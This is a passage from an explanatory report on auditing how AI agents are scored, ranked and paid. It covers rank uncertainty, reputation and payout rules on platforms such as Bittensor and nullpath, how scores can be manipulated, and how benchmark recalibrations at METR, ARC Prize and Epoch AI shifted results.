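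### Reporting a range of ranks

If luck can move an agent several places, an exact rank claims more than the data can support. A *rank set* is the range of ranks an agent could hold given the uncertainty in the scores. The auditor compares the agent with each of the others and counts only the differences that are too large to blame on chance. For *K* agents, the set runs

from 1 + (number of agents shown to be better)
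to *K* − (number of agents shown to be worse)

Suppose Tern is one of 20 bookkeeping agents. Three are clearly better, eight are clearly worse, and the other eight are too close to separate from Tern. Its rank set runs from 4 to 12.

Comparing every pair of agents requires a stricter standard than a single test. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and if the auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of error for each pair, at least one false difference is likely. Holm's method keeps the overall risk at 5 per cent. The auditor tests the strongest result at a level of 0.05/28, the next at 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

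Tasks from the same source also need grouping. Coding benchmarks often take many tasks from one software project, and an agent that knows the project well may succeed at most of them. The tasks then provide less evidence than their number suggests. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on 40 projects with ten tasks each:

| Method | Simulations that falsely ranked one agent above another | Simulations in which every rank set was right |
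|---|---|---|
| Treat all 400 tasks as independent | 18.8% | 81.3% |
| Group tasks by project | 3.5% | 96.5% |

These agents are simulated. In a real benchmark, the size of the error depends on how similar the tasks within each project are. The auditor can group tasks by averaging each agent's results within each project and comparing the 40 averages. At Tern's marketplace, the groups would be clients, because a client with an unusual date format can cause the same mistake in every job for that client. On a leaderboard of votes, the groups would be users, because each person's votes reflect that person's taste.

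When missing labels mean that agents' success rates are known only as ranges, the scorer can give each agent a set of possible ranks, placing one agent above another only if their ranges don't overlap. Ameur and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the midpoints of the ranges were off by 2.5 percentage points. The sets of possible ranks contained every agent's true rank in all 1,000, while ranking by midpoint never gave the right order.

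Rank sets are often wide, which scorers may dislike. To narrow them, a scorer should add new sources before adding more tasks from old ones. Suppose results within a project have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula for panels of judges, ten tasks from one project then give as much information as about 3.6 independent tasks, and all 400 tasks give as much as about 143. Doubling the number of tasks in each project raises the 143 to only 167, while doubling the number of projects raises it to 286.

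## Checking how scores become money or status

Suppose Tern deserves a 90 this month but gets an 89 because of a grading mistake. How much Tern loses depends on the allocation rule. In the table below, which uses invented sums, Tern competes with nine other bookkeeping agents. Their scores add up to 760, the highest of which is 89.5.

| Allocation rule | Tern's pay at 90 | Tern's pay at 89 | Cost of the error |
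|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: the agents divide $10,000 in proportion to their scores | $1,059 | $1,048 | $11 |
| Tiers: $1,200 for 90 or more, $900 for 80 to 89.9 | $1,200 | $900 | $300 |
| Threshold: a $2,000 contract for each agent with 90 or more | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Winner takes most: $7,000 for first place, $1,500 for second | $7,000 | $1,500 | $5,500 |

If Tern had deserved 95 and got 94, it would have lost about $10 under the proportional rule and nothing under the other three. Small errors affect every agent's pay under the proportional rule, but only that of the few agents close to a boundary under the others. To measure the effect, the auditor can raise and lower each score by its margin of error, rerun the allocation, and add up how much money moves between agents. A marketplace with few agents near its threshold can use a less accurate grader.

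Proportional pay has its own weakness, because it rewards operators for entering more agents. If Tern's operator entered an identical second agent that also scored 90, the two would receive $1,915 in total, compared with $1,059 for Tern alone.

### Tiers and penalties

EvoMap is a platform where AI agents publish assets for other agents to reuse. According to EvoMap's *Reputation System*, every agent starts with 50 points out of 100. The score affects an agent's place in search results, and an agent below 30 earns only half the usual credits. An agent needs at least 65 points to take on a bounty (a paid task) of 10 credits or more, 40 points for one of 5 credits, and 20 points for one of 1 credit.

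Agents lose points for violations. One that departs from the consensus when it validates an asset gets a penalty of 5 points, and the published rule makes no exception for an agent that was right. Penalties shrink by 3 per cent a day, so a wrong penalty takes ln 0.5 / ln 0.97, or about 23 days, to halve. If nothing else changes, the same wrong 5-point penalty has very different effects on three agents:

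| Score before | Score after | What the agent loses | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 85 | Possibly some places in search results | Gradual recovery |
| 66 | 61 | Access to bounties of 10 credits or more | 53 days |
| 32 | 27 | Half its earnings | 31 days |

An auditor should also recompute the recovery times. EvoMap says full recovery from its heaviest single penalty, 30 points, takes roughly three months. But nearly 2 of the 30 points remain after 90 days under its own formula, and the penalty disappears only after 135 days.

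Agents on another platform, nullpath, also start at 50. According to nullpath's *Reputation*, an agent gains 1 point for a successful job and loses 2 for a failed one. It loses 5 points when a job is disputed and regains only 2 if it wins the dispute. An agent with at least 60 points and ten jobs gets its money immediately instead of after a 24-hour hold. One unfounded complaint therefore drops an agent from 62 points to 57, and winning the dispute brings it back only to 59, which is too low for immediate payment.

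Reaching 60 points is also weak evidence of quality, because agents with very different success rates can do it and a client who sees only the tier can't tell them apart. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time gains 0.7 points per job on average and needs about 14 jobs to climb from 50 to 60. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time gains an average of 0.1 points per job and needs about 100 jobs.

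### Yuma Consensus step by step

Bittensor's validators score the miners, and their influence depends on how much they have deposited, which is called their stake. A validator may have an interest in certain miners. The network's designers wanted to stop a minority of validators from overpaying its favourites, and the formula they chose is called Yuma Consensus. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* and Bittensor's *Emissions* set out the calculation, which by default runs about every 72 minutes in each subnet:

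1. Each validator gives the miners weights, which the software rescales so that they add up to 1.
2. For each miner, the software finds the highest weight that validators with at least half of the stake support, meaning that they gave that weight or more. This is the consensus.
3. It cuts every weight above the consensus down to the consensus.
4. It multiplies each weight by the validator's share of the stake and adds up the results.
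5. It divides each miner's total by the sum of all the miners' totals. The result is the miner's share of the miners' pay.
6. It pays validators according to their *bonds*. A validator's bond with a miner is the part of the miner's total in step 4 that came from that validator, averaged over time, with the newest round counting for 10 per cent. A validator with a 30 per cent bond in a miner that earns a tenth of the miners' pay gets 3 per cent of the validators' pay from it.

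Suppose validators with 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the stake give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The consensus is 0.3, because validators with 60 per cent of the stake gave at least that score and only 25 per cent gave 0.9. The software therefore cuts the 0.9 to 0.3.

- before the cut: 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.41
- after the cut: 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.26

The third validator also wasted most of its influence, because the 0.6 that the software removed does not go to any other miner.

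The correction can lower a validator's weight but cannot raise it. Bittensor's documentation points out that a minority cannot lower an honest miner's consensus weight but can still lower the miner's pay. If the largest validator had given 0 instead of 0.2, the consensus would have stayed at 0.3 and the total would have fallen to 0.18. The validator would have given up its own income from that miner, but it might accept that loss to hurt a competitor.

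A majority holder can do much more. Suppose one owner holds the second and third validators, and so controls 60 per cent of the stake. If both give the miner 0.9, the consensus is 0.9, the software cuts nothing, and the total is 0.62. If both give 0, no positive weight has more than 40 per cent support, so the consensus is 0 and the miner earns nothing, whatever the largest validator gave it. *Agentic, Context-Aware Risk Intelligence in the Internet of Value* (2026) lists this as a remaining risk and relies on the governance of stake distribution to reduce it. By Bittensor's own account, when validators disagree widely, a group with only 40 per cent of the stake, whose miners do 30 per cent of the useful work, can gain a majority over time.

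Lui and Sun found that in more than half of the subnets, under 1 per cent of wallets held 51 per cent of the stake. That percentage makes control look narrower than it was, because most wallets belonged to miners, whose own stake does not count in the formula. A validator's wallet can also hold deposits from many people. An auditor can still conclude that a handful of validators often decided who got paid.

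Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their calculations, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2 per cent to around 20 per cent. A large holder could escape the cap by spreading its stake over many wallets.

The auditor should also look for payments that do not depend on scores. If a Bittensor subnet has no valid weights, the software pays out according to stake. If the miners' shares are all zero, the validators receive the miners' part. An account that the network removes before a payout gets nothing for that round, whatever work it did.

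### Copied scores

Yuma Consensus pays validators for agreeing with each other. In the example, the largest validator gave the miner a weight of 0.2 and got a bond of 0.08 / 0.26, or 31 per cent, although it held 40 per cent of the stake. If it had given the consensus weight of 0.3, its bond would have been 40 per cent. A higher weight would not have increased the bond further because the software would have cut the weight to 0.3.

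A validator therefore does best by predicting the consensus, and the easiest way to do that is to copy it. Bittensor publishes all the weights so that anyone can check the payouts, but this also lets a validator calculate the stake-weighted median of the others' weights and submit that. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers earned more per token than any honest validator, without paying to test any miners. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper by Opentensor, proves that reporting the consensus gives the highest reward in a single round, assuming for simplicity that the other validators' weights and the miners' pay stay fixed.

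Validators sometimes have a practical reason to copy others' scores, beyond laziness. *Weight Copying*, from the network-tracking website Taostats, explains that miners on some subnets ignore validators with little stake. A new validator may copy at first to earn good returns, which attract deposits and give it enough stake to get answers.

Copying can make the evidence for a miner's score look much stronger than it is. If five validators give a miner the same weight and four of them copied the fifth, only one has examined the miner's work. Bad miners can then keep earning for longer, and good new ones can take longer to get noticed.

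To deter copying, Bittensor encrypts the weights and reveals them only after one or more rounds, so that a copier has to use old ones. This fails if the miners' quality barely changes, because the old weights are still nearly right. The working paper also suggests giving validators occasional test outputs whose quality is already known. If a validator meets such a test with probability *p*, the penalty for failing should be on the order of 1/*p* times what the validator gains by not doing the work, or about 100 times if 1 per cent of cases are tests. Opentensor left this idea for later.

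An auditor who compares only the weights may accuse the wrong validator of copying. The working paper shows that when two series of weights follow each other, each can look like a delayed copy of the other, and an honest validator with a slow connection may always seem to be behind. A better test is to enter a miner and suddenly make its work much worse. Validators who test miners themselves should lower its weight before the others' new weights become public, while copiers can react only afterwards. The auditor can also ask each validator for the requests it sent to miners.

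### Does pay follow performance?

Lui and Sun used 6,664,830 daily records, running to February 2025, to calculate how closely reward correlated with stake and with performance in each of the 64 subnets. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| | Reward and stake | Reward and performance | Stake and performance |
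|---|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | About 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 | About 0 |

They conclude that pay on the network depends mostly on stake and only weakly on quality. This conclusion warrants caution partly because they work at FLock.io, a company in the same field, but more because of what their numbers measure.

For miners, "performance" is a figure called trust, which is calculated from the validators' scores. Bittensor defines it as the miner's total after the cut divided by its total before. The miner in the example has a trust of 0.26 / 0.41, or 0.63. If every validator gives a poor miner 0.01, nothing is cut, so the miner has a trust of 1 but earns almost nothing. Trust shows whether any validators rated a miner above the consensus, so its correlation with pay could be low even if pay followed quality perfectly. For validators, the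 performance figure measures agreement with the consensus, so a copier does very well on it.

The correlation between miners' stake and reward may also arise because successful miners leave their earnings staked. A miner's own stake is not part of the formula for its pay, so it is unlikely to raise that pay directly. For validators, the formula sets pay in proportion to stake by design, much as a company pays dividends per share.

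The same problem affects the remedies that Lui and Sun tested. Adding trust to the formula for miners' pay raised the correlation between trust and pay by up to 0.36, but paying miners for trust was almost bound to raise it. To find out whether Bittensor pays for good work, an auditor needs experts with no stake in the network to provide reference labels for a random sample of the miners' output.

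The payout rules have changed several times since the data ended. In February 2025, each subnet got its own token, which it now uses to pay its participants. A validator's influence depends on its stake in that token plus 18 per cent of its stake in Bittensor's main currency. By default, miners and validators still each get 41 per cent of a subnet's pay and the subnet's owner gets 18 per cent, but owners can now change the split as long as miners get at least 33 per cent and validators no more than 50. The network has grown too. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each.

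The rule for dividing new coins among the subnets has changed even more often. Bittensor's *Emission* says that from November 2025 to June 2026 the division was based on how much currency people moved in and out of each subnet. Taostats' *Tao Flow & Net Tao Flow* describes a May 2026 revision that subtracted the network's own subsidies. In June, the network went back to dividing coins by the average price of each subnet's token.

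The newest version favours the strongest subnets. After the software has calculated a subnet's share from its token price, it multiplies the share by

1 / (1 + (*midpoint* / *share*)<sup>3</sup>)

and rescales the results. By default, the midpoint is the 32nd-highest share. A subnet at the midpoint keeps half its weight, one with twice that share keeps eight-ninths, and one with half of it keeps only a ninth. Near the midpoint, a 1 per cent fall in a subnet's share therefore costs it about 2.5 per cent of its coins, before the rescaling.

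Published descriptions of Bittensor's emission rules disagree about which rule applied when, so an auditor who wants to recompute a payout needs the version of the software that ran at the time. Bittensor's guide, last updated on 3 August 2026, still gives the older proportional rule, although Taostats' *How emission is determined* dates the new one to 27 July. Bittensor's *Emissions* includes a snapshot from 11 August labelled as predating the new rules.

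### The price of a better score

Even an accurate scoring system will attract manipulation if a better score costs less than it brings in. Without counting the effort, manipulation pays when

(extra chance of winning) × (value of the prize) > (cost of the extra points) + (chance of getting caught) × (penalty)

Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of raising an ERC-8004 agent's score on Base with the money these agents had received. A typical agent needs one rating to reach a score of 90, and that rating costs $0.0027. The median agent had received $0.70, which is 259 times as much, and the average was $16.74. If nobody punishes false ratings, a false rating pays for itself when it raises the median agent's income by more than about 0.4 per cent.

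However, the $0.70 is what an agent had already received, not what a better score would add. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether manipulation cost anyone money. They also left out payments to wallets shared by several agents, so the true median may be higher or lower. Few people would manipulate a score for a share of 70 cents, but a program that does it for thousands of agents could make the effort worthwhile.

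An auditor can do the same calculation for every threshold in a marketplace, using the cheapest way to gain the missing points. On nullpath, for example, an agent needs ten successful jobs to get from 50 to 60. Suppose its operator poses as the client for ten $1 jobs and the platform keeps 10 per cent of each payment. The agent then qualifies for instant payment at a total cost of $1. If it goes on to take $500 from a real client and deliver nothing, the 24-hour hold no longer protects that client.

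Xiong and colleagues recommend that the cost of influencing a score grow with the money that depends on it. Raters could put down a deposit they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating, or a rating could count for more if the rater has paid the agent more. Weighting ratings by payment helps only if the rater and the agent have different owners.

### Limiting the loss

Another approach is to accept that scores will sometimes be wrong and limit how much a client can lose. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system in which each agent assigns a dollar amount of trust to each agent it trusts. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust with enough unused capacity connects the payer to the seller.

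Suppose a firm's purchasing agent trusts Tern for $100, and Tern trusts another agent, Finch, for $30. The purchasing agent can pay Finch up to $30, even if the two have never dealt with each other. If it pays the full $30, the money goes straight to Finch, and the software reserves $30 on both links of the chain. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

- If it is positive, the software releases both reservations and adds a direct link of $30 from the buyer to Finch.
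- If it is neutral, the software releases the reservations and changes nothing else.
- If it is negative, both links permanently lose $30. The buyer's trust in Tern falls to $70, because Tern had vouched for Finch.

Any payment from an honest agent to a dishonest one has to cross a link where someone honest trusts someone dishonest. If all such links add up to $20, honest agents can have no more than $20 at risk at any time. A cheat can create 10,000 false identities that trust each other for millions and rate each other highly, but neither raises the $20 limit, so the system can keep the limit without finding coordinated raters.

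A dishonest buyer could also pay honest sellers and then complain, to use up the trust between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues limit this by capping the length of a chain. If a chain can have at most four links, a buyer who has paid honest agents $10 can destroy at most $30 of trust between them.

New sellers can buy their first trust from a *TrustRoot*, an agent that the system treats as honest from the start. The seller, honest or not, pays a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives, so a cheat who wants to take $50 from clients must first spend $50.

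The limit holds only if the TrustRoots are honest and all payments use one currency. Honest clients also have to give their feedback in time, because the system treats a missing verdict as neutral and releases the trust for further payments.

AgentValve does not need an accurate public score, but it does need clients who can recognise bad work. If a client wrongly approves a faulty ledger, the seller gains trust and can sell more faulty ledgers. Losses are bounded but can still be large, because an agent that works honestly for a year may build up thousands of dollars of trust and then take the money without delivering. An auditor would have to check how much trust each seller has accumulated and whether anything stops the seller from using it all at once.

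Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a private copy of the Ethereum software, using a network derived from real transactions between January and August 2026. Losses stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 false identities. But a record of who paid whom only approximates who trusts whom, and the test doesn't show how often real clients would find a chain to the seller they want. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum prices, which is reasonable for a $50 job but too much for one worth a few cents.

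## Checking a recalibration

Tern lost its contract because the marketplace replaced its AI judge and re-marked ten jobs that Tern had already finished. The judge is only one of the things a scorer can change without any new work by the agents:

| What changes | Example | What the auditor needs to recompute the scores |
|---|---|---|
| The judge model | A newer version re-marks old jobs | The stored jobs and both versions of the judge |
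| The judge's prompt | New instructions tell the judge to ignore formatting | The stored jobs, the judge and both prompts |
| The task set | The scorer drops faulty tasks or adds new ones | Stored results for dropped tasks, new runs for added ones |
| The weights | Large jobs count twice | The stored marks |
| The formula | The median replaces the mean | The stored marks |
| The scale | Scores run to 1,000 instead of 100 | The stored scores |
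| The threshold | A contract requires 92 instead of 90 | The stored scores |

Some of these changes are easy to overlook. If the marketplace raises its threshold from 90 to 92, it can truthfully say that no score has changed, but the effect on Tern is the same as if it had lowered every score by 2 points. A marketplace that rents its judge may also get a new version without asking for one if the developer updates the model but keeps its name.

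### Correct changes with unfair results

Suppose the marketplace learns that its judge misreads a date format, and re-marks the jobs of every operator who complained. Tern's score rises from 62 to 92. Fifty other agents lost marks to the same fault, but their operators never noticed. The corrected marks are all right, but the contracts now go to the agents with the most attentive operators.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, took a shortcut of this kind in January 2026 after finding faults in two problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one fault was in the grader, so Epoch could re-mark the stored answers. The other was in the question itself, so models had to answer it again, but Epoch re-ran only those that had scored over 10 per cent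 on Tier 4. Weaker models could not gain the mark for that problem, which was worth about 2 per cent of the total. They probably lost little, because only two of the re-run models solved the corrected problem. In a marketplace, the same shortcut could keep an agent below a threshold.

Timing can also make a correct change unfair. If the marketplace has a fixed number of contracts, every agent that moves up displaces another, whose operator may have turned down other work because they were relying on the old rule.

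### Four documented changes

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, by fitting a curve of success rate against task length to results from about 230 tasks. On 3 March 2026, METR removed a penalty on steep curves from the calculation, calling it a mistake (METR, 2026). The penalty had flattened the curves, which tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed earlier models' horizons less. After the correction, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, was 11 hours 59 minutes.

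The penalty had generally lowered the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. The same fix could therefore lower a strong model's result on one measure and raise it on the other.

The log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records the correction in one line. METR published the full explanation 17 days later, with the old formula and a chart of the old and new values. The analysis code and raw data are public, so an outsider can rerun the calculation with and without the penalty.

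**METR's new task suite.** In January 2026, METR (2026) had already made a larger change. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and moved its tests to different software. The models had to do the new tasks, so this was more than a re-marking, but the models themselves were the same. METR's table gives old and new values for seven of them:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
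|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The seven models stayed in the same order, so a prize for first place would have gone to the same model, but o3 would have crossed a two-hour threshold. If GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had split $10,000 in proportion to their horizons, GPT-5's share would have risen from $3,232 to $4,007. Older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

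To test the software on its own, METR ran the old tasks on both systems with five models. The horizon of o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, the two systems gave nearly the same results for the three models METR tried. METR concluded that most of the overall change came from the tasks and from chance. It published the data for both suites.

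METR also pointed out that the new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals, but an auditor should not accept this as proof that a recalibration is harmless. As METR notes, those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites have many tasks in common. Estimates from two versions that share most of their tasks should agree much more closely than the intervals require.

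The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of 135 small games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the original scoring rule. For each level an AI agent completed, the number of actions a human needed was divided by the number the agent needed, and the result was squared. The human figure came from the second-best player, and a level could earn no more than 100 per cent. According to the *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, switched to the median player and raised the limit to 115 per cent on 14 April 2026.

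Suppose the second-best player needed 10 actions for a level and the median player 16:

| Agent's actions | Old score | New score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 115% | 15 |
| 20 | 25% | 64% | 39 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.6% | 1.6 |

All three agents gain, but the one in the middle gains far more than the others.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the second-best player's count impossible to match. Second, a player who easily beat the humans on most levels could still score below 100 per cent because of one poor level. ARC Prize put the net effect at half a percentage point for both humans and AI.

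Half a percentage point is a large difference on the official ranking, where all four models tested at release scored below 0.5 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37 per cent, GPT-5.4 at 0.26 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25, so a slightly larger gain for one model than another could change the order.

An auditor can also work out which way an announced change could move scores. The new rule cannot lower a score on the same records, because the median player never needs fewer actions than the second-best one, and a higher limit can only raise a score or leave it unchanged. If a score falls after such a change, something else must have affected it, such as new runs or altered games.

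ARC Prize replaced 15 of the 25 public games with new versions on the same day it introduced the new rule, so outsiders cannot easily separate the effects of the two changes. It released 342 recordings of people playing the public games, which let anyone recompute the human baselines for them. But the official ranking uses 55 private games, so no outsider can reproduce the change in those scores.

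On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected set and that the ranking stayed similar.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing firm's article that draws on secondary leaderboards, gives GPT-5.5 about 35.4 per cent on the old Tier 4 and 72.5 per cent on the new one. It attributes most of the rise to the corrected errors. The published counts make it possible to check how much the corrections could explain:

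1. The old score covered 48 private problems, so 35.4 per cent means 17 correct answers.
2. Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. In the most favourable case, GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 before and solved all 12 corrected ones afterwards.
3. That would give 29 correct answers out of 41, or 70.7 per cent.

The reported score is higher than this extreme case allows, so something else probably changed too, such as the run or the settings.

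Epoch AI kept the old version of the benchmark and its changelog online, but *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) makes only 12 of the 338 remaining problems public, so outsiders have to take the new scores on trust. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and whose models it ranks, has exclusive access to some of the problems.

### Comparing both versions on the same records

An auditor with access to the scorer's records can do better than compare two published tables:

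1. *Freeze the old version.* The scorer keeps the old judge, prompt, tasks and formula in working order.
2. *Record the reason and the new rule before anyone sees the new scores.* The scorer deposits the document, or its digital fingerprint, with an outside party.
3. *Score the same records under both versions.* If the scorer is making several changes, the auditor adds them one at a time. Arena changed both its method of spotting failed commands and its formula in October 2026, and the two would need separate runs.
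4. *List every agent that crosses a threshold, and everyone who gains or loses money.*
5. *Keep a way back.* The scorer states in advance what result would make it return to the old version, and how long it will keep that version running.

You can learn little about step 4 from the average change in the scores. Suppose the marketplace has 2,000 agents and pays $2,000 for each contract. A new judge raises the average score by only 0.1 points, but 61 agents rise above 90 and 49 fall below it. As a result, 110 operators gain or lose a contract, and those contracts are worth $220,000. The marketplace will report only the net change of 12 extra contracts, worth $24,000.

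Some of the 110 may have moved by chance, because an AI judge does not always give the same mark twice. The auditor can run the old judge a second time and count how many agents cross the line. If 40 do, ordinary variation may explain a large part of the 110.

Next, the auditor should look for a pattern among the 61 winners. If one developer's model powers 20 per cent of the agents just below the threshold, it should power about 12 of the winners. If it powers 30 of them, the auditor should find out whether the new judge comes from the same developer, and have experts re-mark some of those agents' jobs.

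A new formula also needs a test on altered records. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although no result got worse, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now drop more steeply. In a marketplace that used such a formula, an operator could lose a contract because its agent did better on easy jobs. The auditor can check for this by raising one result at a time and confirming that no score falls.

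Step 2 matters because a scorer usually has several defensible formulas. METR tried a range of reasonable curves on Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest 50% horizon was about one and a half times the lowest. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would have cut the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and METR considers that choice reasonable too. A scorer that has such results before it chooses a formula can pick the one that favours its partners and still give an honest-sounding reason.

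However, a scorer often discovers a fault only by looking at results. ARC Prize had seen nearly a million score reports before it changed its rule. A scorer who has already seen the results can design the correction on half of the records and test it on the other half, using a criterion that ignores who gains. METR's comparison of curves suggests one such criterion, which is how well each curve predicts the results on a group of related tasks after being fitted only to the other tasks. A version with the same steepness for every model did best on this test, but METR used a different version for its published figures.

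### Linking two scales

A scorer that moves to a new scale has to translate its old thresholds and records. The usual method is to score some agents on both scales and measure the difference. Suppose five agents go through the old and new versions, and a contract requires 90 on the old scale:

| Agent | Old score | New score | Change | New score minus 8 | New score minus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
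| Finch | 74 | 78 | +4 | 70 | 73 |
| Crane | 78 | 98 | +20 | 90 | 93 |
| Heron | 83 | 88 | +5 | 80 | 83 |
| Plover | 86 | 92 | +6 | 84 | 87 |
| Wren | 91 | 96 | +5 | 88 | 91 |

The average change is 8 points, so the scorer might subtract 8 from every new score. Wren would then lose its contract and Crane would get one. But no agent's score rose by close to 8 points. Crane's jump raised the average, so subtracting 8 lowers the other four scores too much.

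Subtracting the median change of 5 points is fairer to those four, whose translated scores are then within a point of their old ones, but it still leaves Crane 15 points higher than before. A more flexible formula wouldn't fix this, because Finch and Heron had old scores on either side of Crane's and rose by 4 and 5 points. No smooth conversion based on the old score alone could add 20 points in between. The two versions rate Crane differently relative to the others, and changing the scale can't show which rating is right.

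The auditor should therefore set Crane aside and ask:

- Did all of Crane's jobs gain marks, or only a few with something in common, such as a date format?
- Did both versions use exactly the same records?
- How far does Crane's score move if the same judge marks the jobs twice?
- Does Crane share a developer with the new judge, or did its operator help to design the change?
- Do experts who see neither mark agree with the old score or the new one?

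If the experts support the new score, the old version of the judge had underrated Crane, and its rise is fair to the other four agents. If they support the old score, the new judge has a differential error, and the marketplace should not use it for contracts until it knows which other agents benefit from the error. Five agents are too few to rule out more cases like Crane's. The linking group should include agents of every common type, with extra agents near the threshold.

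METR's new task suite shows the same difficulty in real data. The ratio of new to old time horizon was 1.07 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.55 for GPT-5 and 0.42 for one version of GPT-4, so no single multiplier fits them all. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had scored, partly because some were no longer available, and nobody can reliably convert the other 19 old scores to the new scale.

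### What fixed reference examples can prove

Many scorers check for unwanted changes by having the judge re-mark a fixed set of labelled examples, or anchors, at regular intervals. If its agreement with the labels drops, something has changed. Li explains that steady agreement does not show that the judge is right about new agents, because a fixed set cannot reflect anything new in the work they submit.

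Suppose the set contains 50 good ledgers and 50 bad ones, and every month the judge passes 45 of the good ones and fails 40 of the bad ones. In June, a new kind of agent starts splitting each ledger into many small files. The judge cannot reliably follow ledgers split this way, and passes only 60 per cent of this agent's good work. The monthly check still gives 45 and 40. Li found that judges' errors differ between successive versions of an agent, so the marketplace also needs fresh labels for recent work.

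The total can stay the same even when the judge has changed. The old judge is wrong about 15 of the 100 examples. If a new judge is wrong about 15 different ones, both agree with the labels 85 times, but they disagree with each other on 30 examples. The auditor should therefore compare the two judges' verdicts on each example. The scorer should also keep some examples away from the staff who write the judge's prompt, because they could otherwise adjust the prompt until the judge passes this particular set.

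### Change control

Banks have long faced the same problem with the models that score borrowers. In 2011 guidance, US bank supervisors told banks to test the original and adjusted models side by side against actual outcomes, and to reconsider the adjustment if the adjusted model did no better. They also wanted people independent of the developers to review material changes, and banks to log every change to the code.

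A marketplace can apply these rules with few changes. The person who proposes a new judge should not be the one who approves it, and the log should record who did each. Correcting a typo in a prompt needs less scrutiny than introducing a new judge, but the auditor should still run the comparison for a sample of changes labelled minor. Small changes also add up. If the marketplace makes one a month and each lowers Tern's score by 0.3 points, Tern loses 3.6 points in a year. The auditor should therefore compare the current version with last year's as well as last month's.

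The marketplace can compare scores with real outcomes only for agents that still get contracts. If a recalibration drops a good agent below 90, that agent gets no more contracts and can't prove the new score wrong. Lenders know this problem well, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. The marketplace can limit the problem by giving a few small, randomly chosen jobs to agents just below the threshold and having experts check the work.

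## How one error spreads

A wrong mark, such as the 62 that Tern got instead of a 92, can do harm long after the grader gave it. Suppose Tern's marketplace scores each agent on its latest ten jobs, and a contract is worth $2,000 and brings eight new jobs. After the change of judge, the mistake has these effects:

| Stage | With the wrong 62 | With the correct 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Tern's score | 89.5 | 92.5 |
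| Threshold of 90 | Missed | Cleared |
| Pay | $0 | $2,000 |
| New jobs next month | 0 | 8 |

The 62 was the eighth of Tern's ten marks, so eight new jobs would have pushed it out of the score even if nobody had noticed the mistake. Without the contract, Tern gets no new jobs, so the 62 stays in its score.

### From grades to funding

A grader that is usually right can still send much of the money to bad agents. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are good, and the scorer funds every agent that the grader passes. The grader passes 90 per cent of the good agents and 5 per cent of the bad ones, so the scorer funds 90 good agents and 45 bad ones. The grader is right about 945 of the 1,000 agents, yet a third of the funded agents are bad, because there are nine times as many bad agents as good ones to begin with.

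The scorer could add a second check with the same error rates and fund only the agents that pass both. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of *c*, the second check passes a bad agent that the first one passed with probability

0.05 + *c* × 0.95

The average correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured between AI judges was 0.21. If it applied separately to good and bad agents here, the second check would pass about a quarter of the 45 bad agents:

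| Second check | Good agents funded | Bad agents funded | Share of places that go to bad agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| Independent errors | 81 | 2 | 3% |
| Correlation of 0.21 | 83 | 11 | 12% |
| Same errors | 90 | 45 | 33% |

The independent check also rejects nine more good agents, so it has a cost.

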